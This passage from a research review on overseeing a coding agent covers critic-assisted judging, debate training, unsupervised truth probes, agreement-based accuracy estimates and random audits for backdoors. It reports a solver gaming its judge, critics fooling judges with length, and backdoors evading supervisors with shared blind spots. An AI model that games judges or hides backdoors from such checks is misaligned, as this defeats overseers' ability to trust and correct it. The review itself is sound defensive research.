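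The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the judge mainly got better at identifying wrong solutions, which is what a supervisor of the coding agent needs. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one, because it summarized the critic's opinion instead of verifying it.

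A supervisor who relies on a critic also adopts its mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that for one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Harder questions may explain part of the drop, since those are the ones critics get wrong. The judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may have shared weaknesses. If a critic misses every backdoor of a certain kind, the labels for those backdoors stay wrong, and the student can learn the exception.

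The critic in those experiments was not trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions. The judge, a weaker model kept fixed during training, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

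Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level for many training steps. A model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the gain of about two points, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

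However, in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A 150-word limit solved this but kept the critic from explaining complicated points. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. A critic that can fool the judge would worsen the labels on honest reports, so an assisted supervisor needs arguments that can be checked, such as a command to run.

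### Relying on the model's own consistency

Another approach uses no labels on the hard cases. If a model has an internal representation of truth, it should rate a claim and its negation in opposite ways. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in 2022, looks for a direction in the model's activations that has this property. The researcher shows the model each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no," and trains a linear probe to minimize

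loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from answering one half every time.

The loss formula uses no labels, so a supervisor's mistakes can't affect it. But it doesn't refer to truth either, so a probe that tracks what the supervisor would believe can also reach zero loss by assigning one version a probability of one and the other a probability of zero. UK AISI also points out that consistency methods compare a question with only a limited set of related ones, and nobody knows whether consistency within any such set is enough to make a model consistent overall.

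Canavan and colleagues tested such methods under three conditions that a supervisor of hard tasks would probably face. They used Llama 3.1 models that had learned only to continue text. Besides CCS, they tried these methods:

- PCA, which takes the direction along which the "yes" and "no" versions differ most
- bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples and then uses its own labels as a guide for the next round
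- an easy-trained probe, which learns from correct labels on a simple task, judging whether one number is larger than another

They also tested two possible improvements. One trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, in the hope that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. The other combined many probes into an ensemble, since some might track the truth.

### When another feature stands out more than truth

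For the first condition, Canavan and colleagues took grade-school math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a remark that a professor favored one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

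The methods had the same problem with features already present in real text. One test used political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except PCA ensembles gave answers that matched the statement's leaning better than its accuracy. Another test used online comments, and the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched whether the comment was toxic at least about as well as whether it was explicit.

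For the coding agent, the prominent feature might be how confident a report sounds or whether a developer would accept it. Labels on easy cases didn't prevent this kind of mistake, since the probe trained on them made it too.

### When nearly all the examples are safe

The second condition was imbalance. CCS and PCA subtract the average activation of the "yes" versions from each "yes" version's activation, and do the same for "no." This should remove the effect of the added word. But if every training claim is correct, every "yes" version is true and every "no" version is false, so the subtraction should also remove information about truth.

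As expected, both methods did much worse on the mathematics problems when all the training solutions were correct. When all the solutions were incorrect, the methods did about as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

They then used the command sequences with the dummy malware, which are closer to the backdoor problem. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-trained probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Imbalance can't hurt this probe because it isn't trained on the command sequences. But it scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

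A probe trained on comparing numbers could help find malware, which fits the hope that pretraining gives a model a single concept of truth that covers easy and hard cases. But this result comes from one dataset and held for only one of two models. Malicious examples are also a hundred times as common in a training set where they make up 1% of the data as in one with a backdoor in every 10,000 episodes.

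### When a question has no answer

For the third condition, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give solutions very high or very low scores and give opinions scores in between. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

where Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores for the mathematics solutions and the political opinions, and μ_G and μ_P are the averages. The measure is 1 if all the opinions get the average score of the solutions, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores look the same.

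Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none had a relative confidence of 0.6 or more. Even if relative confidence were 0.6 and the average scores were equal, the scores for opinions would vary two thirds as much as those for solutions. Canavan and colleagues add in a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that bootstrapped prompting ended up treating all politically liberal answers as correct. A supervisor therefore couldn't use a method's confidence to tell which reports the model can judge.

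### How much the two hopes helped

The ensembles contained 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or PCA components. One weighting method gave each new probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. The other weighted probes by their performance on the easy task, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons got about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

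PCA ensembles avoided the political-leaning error but failed on the online comments. Mixing the CCS loss with easy labels sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across the three conditions.

These methods may perform even worse than their scores, because Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to make two choices. An unsupervised probe finds a direction but doesn't identify which end means "true," so they chose the end that gave the higher AUROC. They also chose which layer to probe based on results on the unmodified mathematics problems. On the other hand, they didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so methods such as the 2023 confidence loss might do better.

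They warn that failures may go undetected in actual use. If developers use such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, they have no correct labels to check whether it still works.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Shin and colleagues' overlap detector relies on low teacher confidence, and the earlier measurements of expansion used correct labels, so neither would reveal faults that the supervisor confidently passes. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed that agreement among three views can be enough to measure the gap without correct labels. For the coding agent, one judge might read the log, another the code, and a third the bug reports users send later.

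The calculation is simple when half of the reports are dishonest and each judge makes errors equally often in both directions. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of judge i, and let mᵢⱼ be the share of reports on which judges i and j agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent once the truth is known, then

mᵢⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Suppose m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.40 and m₂₃ = 0.30, which means that the pairs agree on 74%, 70% and 65% of reports. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

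(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64

So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and a₁ is 0.9. Dividing m₁₂ and m₁₃ by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.5 for the other two judges, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.75. Two judges would not be enough, because many pairs of accuracies produce the same agreement.

Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 would agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75. Steinhardt and Liang's estimate is therefore correct only if the judges do better than chance. Their general theorem also covers judges who make errors more often in one direction, by using all three judges' answers together. This requires more data when one label is rare.

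The estimate is misleading when the judges share a blind spot. Suppose 10% of reports contain a fault that all three judges miss, and the judges are as accurate as before on the other 90%. They always agree on the faulty 10%, so each m becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1.

| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 91% |
| 2 | 72% | 83% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 78% |

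The judges' shared blind spot lowers their true accuracies and raises the estimated ones. If the judges shared all their errors, they would always agree, and their estimated accuracy would be 100%. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi et al., 2026) applies a related method to language models that judged debates, and notes that it measures agreement with an inferred consensus.

Steinhardt and Liang offer a partial remedy. The judges need to be independent only among reports with the same kind of fault, but each of the three views must distinguish all the kinds. A log fails this condition if it looks the same for a hidden backdoor as for an honest report.

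Very rare faults also barely affect agreement. If 1 in 10,000 reports has a backdoor that all three judges miss, m₁₂ rises from 0.48 to about 0.48005. With a million reports, random variation in m₁₂ is more than ten times as large as that increase.

### How many checks an audit needs

The remaining option is for experts to check a random sample of episodes by hand. If a share p of episodes contain a backdoor, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p. So if experts check n episodes and find no backdoors, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

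| Random checks without a find | Upper bound on the rate | Backdoors that a million episodes could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

At an hour per check, 30,000 checks would take one expert about 15 years of full-time work. If experts notice only half of the backdoors they look at, they need 60,000 checks for the same bound. More checks don't help with a kind of backdoor that experts never notice. The bound applies only to the version of the agent that produced the episodes, so it may not hold after further training.

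An audit has an advantage over planted cases because experts can choose the episodes after the agent has finished, so the agent gets no clue about which ones they will check. Each backdoor they find provides a correct label for a real hard-only point, without the marks of an artificial example.

Ranking episodes by how suspicious they look can help experts find their first examples much faster. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.87, as the easy-trained probe did on the command sequences, and its scores for harmless and dangerous episodes follow normal curves of equal width. In a million episodes with 100 backdoors, the most suspicious 1% would contain about 23 of them. About 1,300 random checks within that 1% would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 30,000 checks over all episodes. But finding none there would be only weak evidence about the other 99% of episodes,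 where most of the backdoors would be, so bounding the overall rate still requires a random sample of all episodes.
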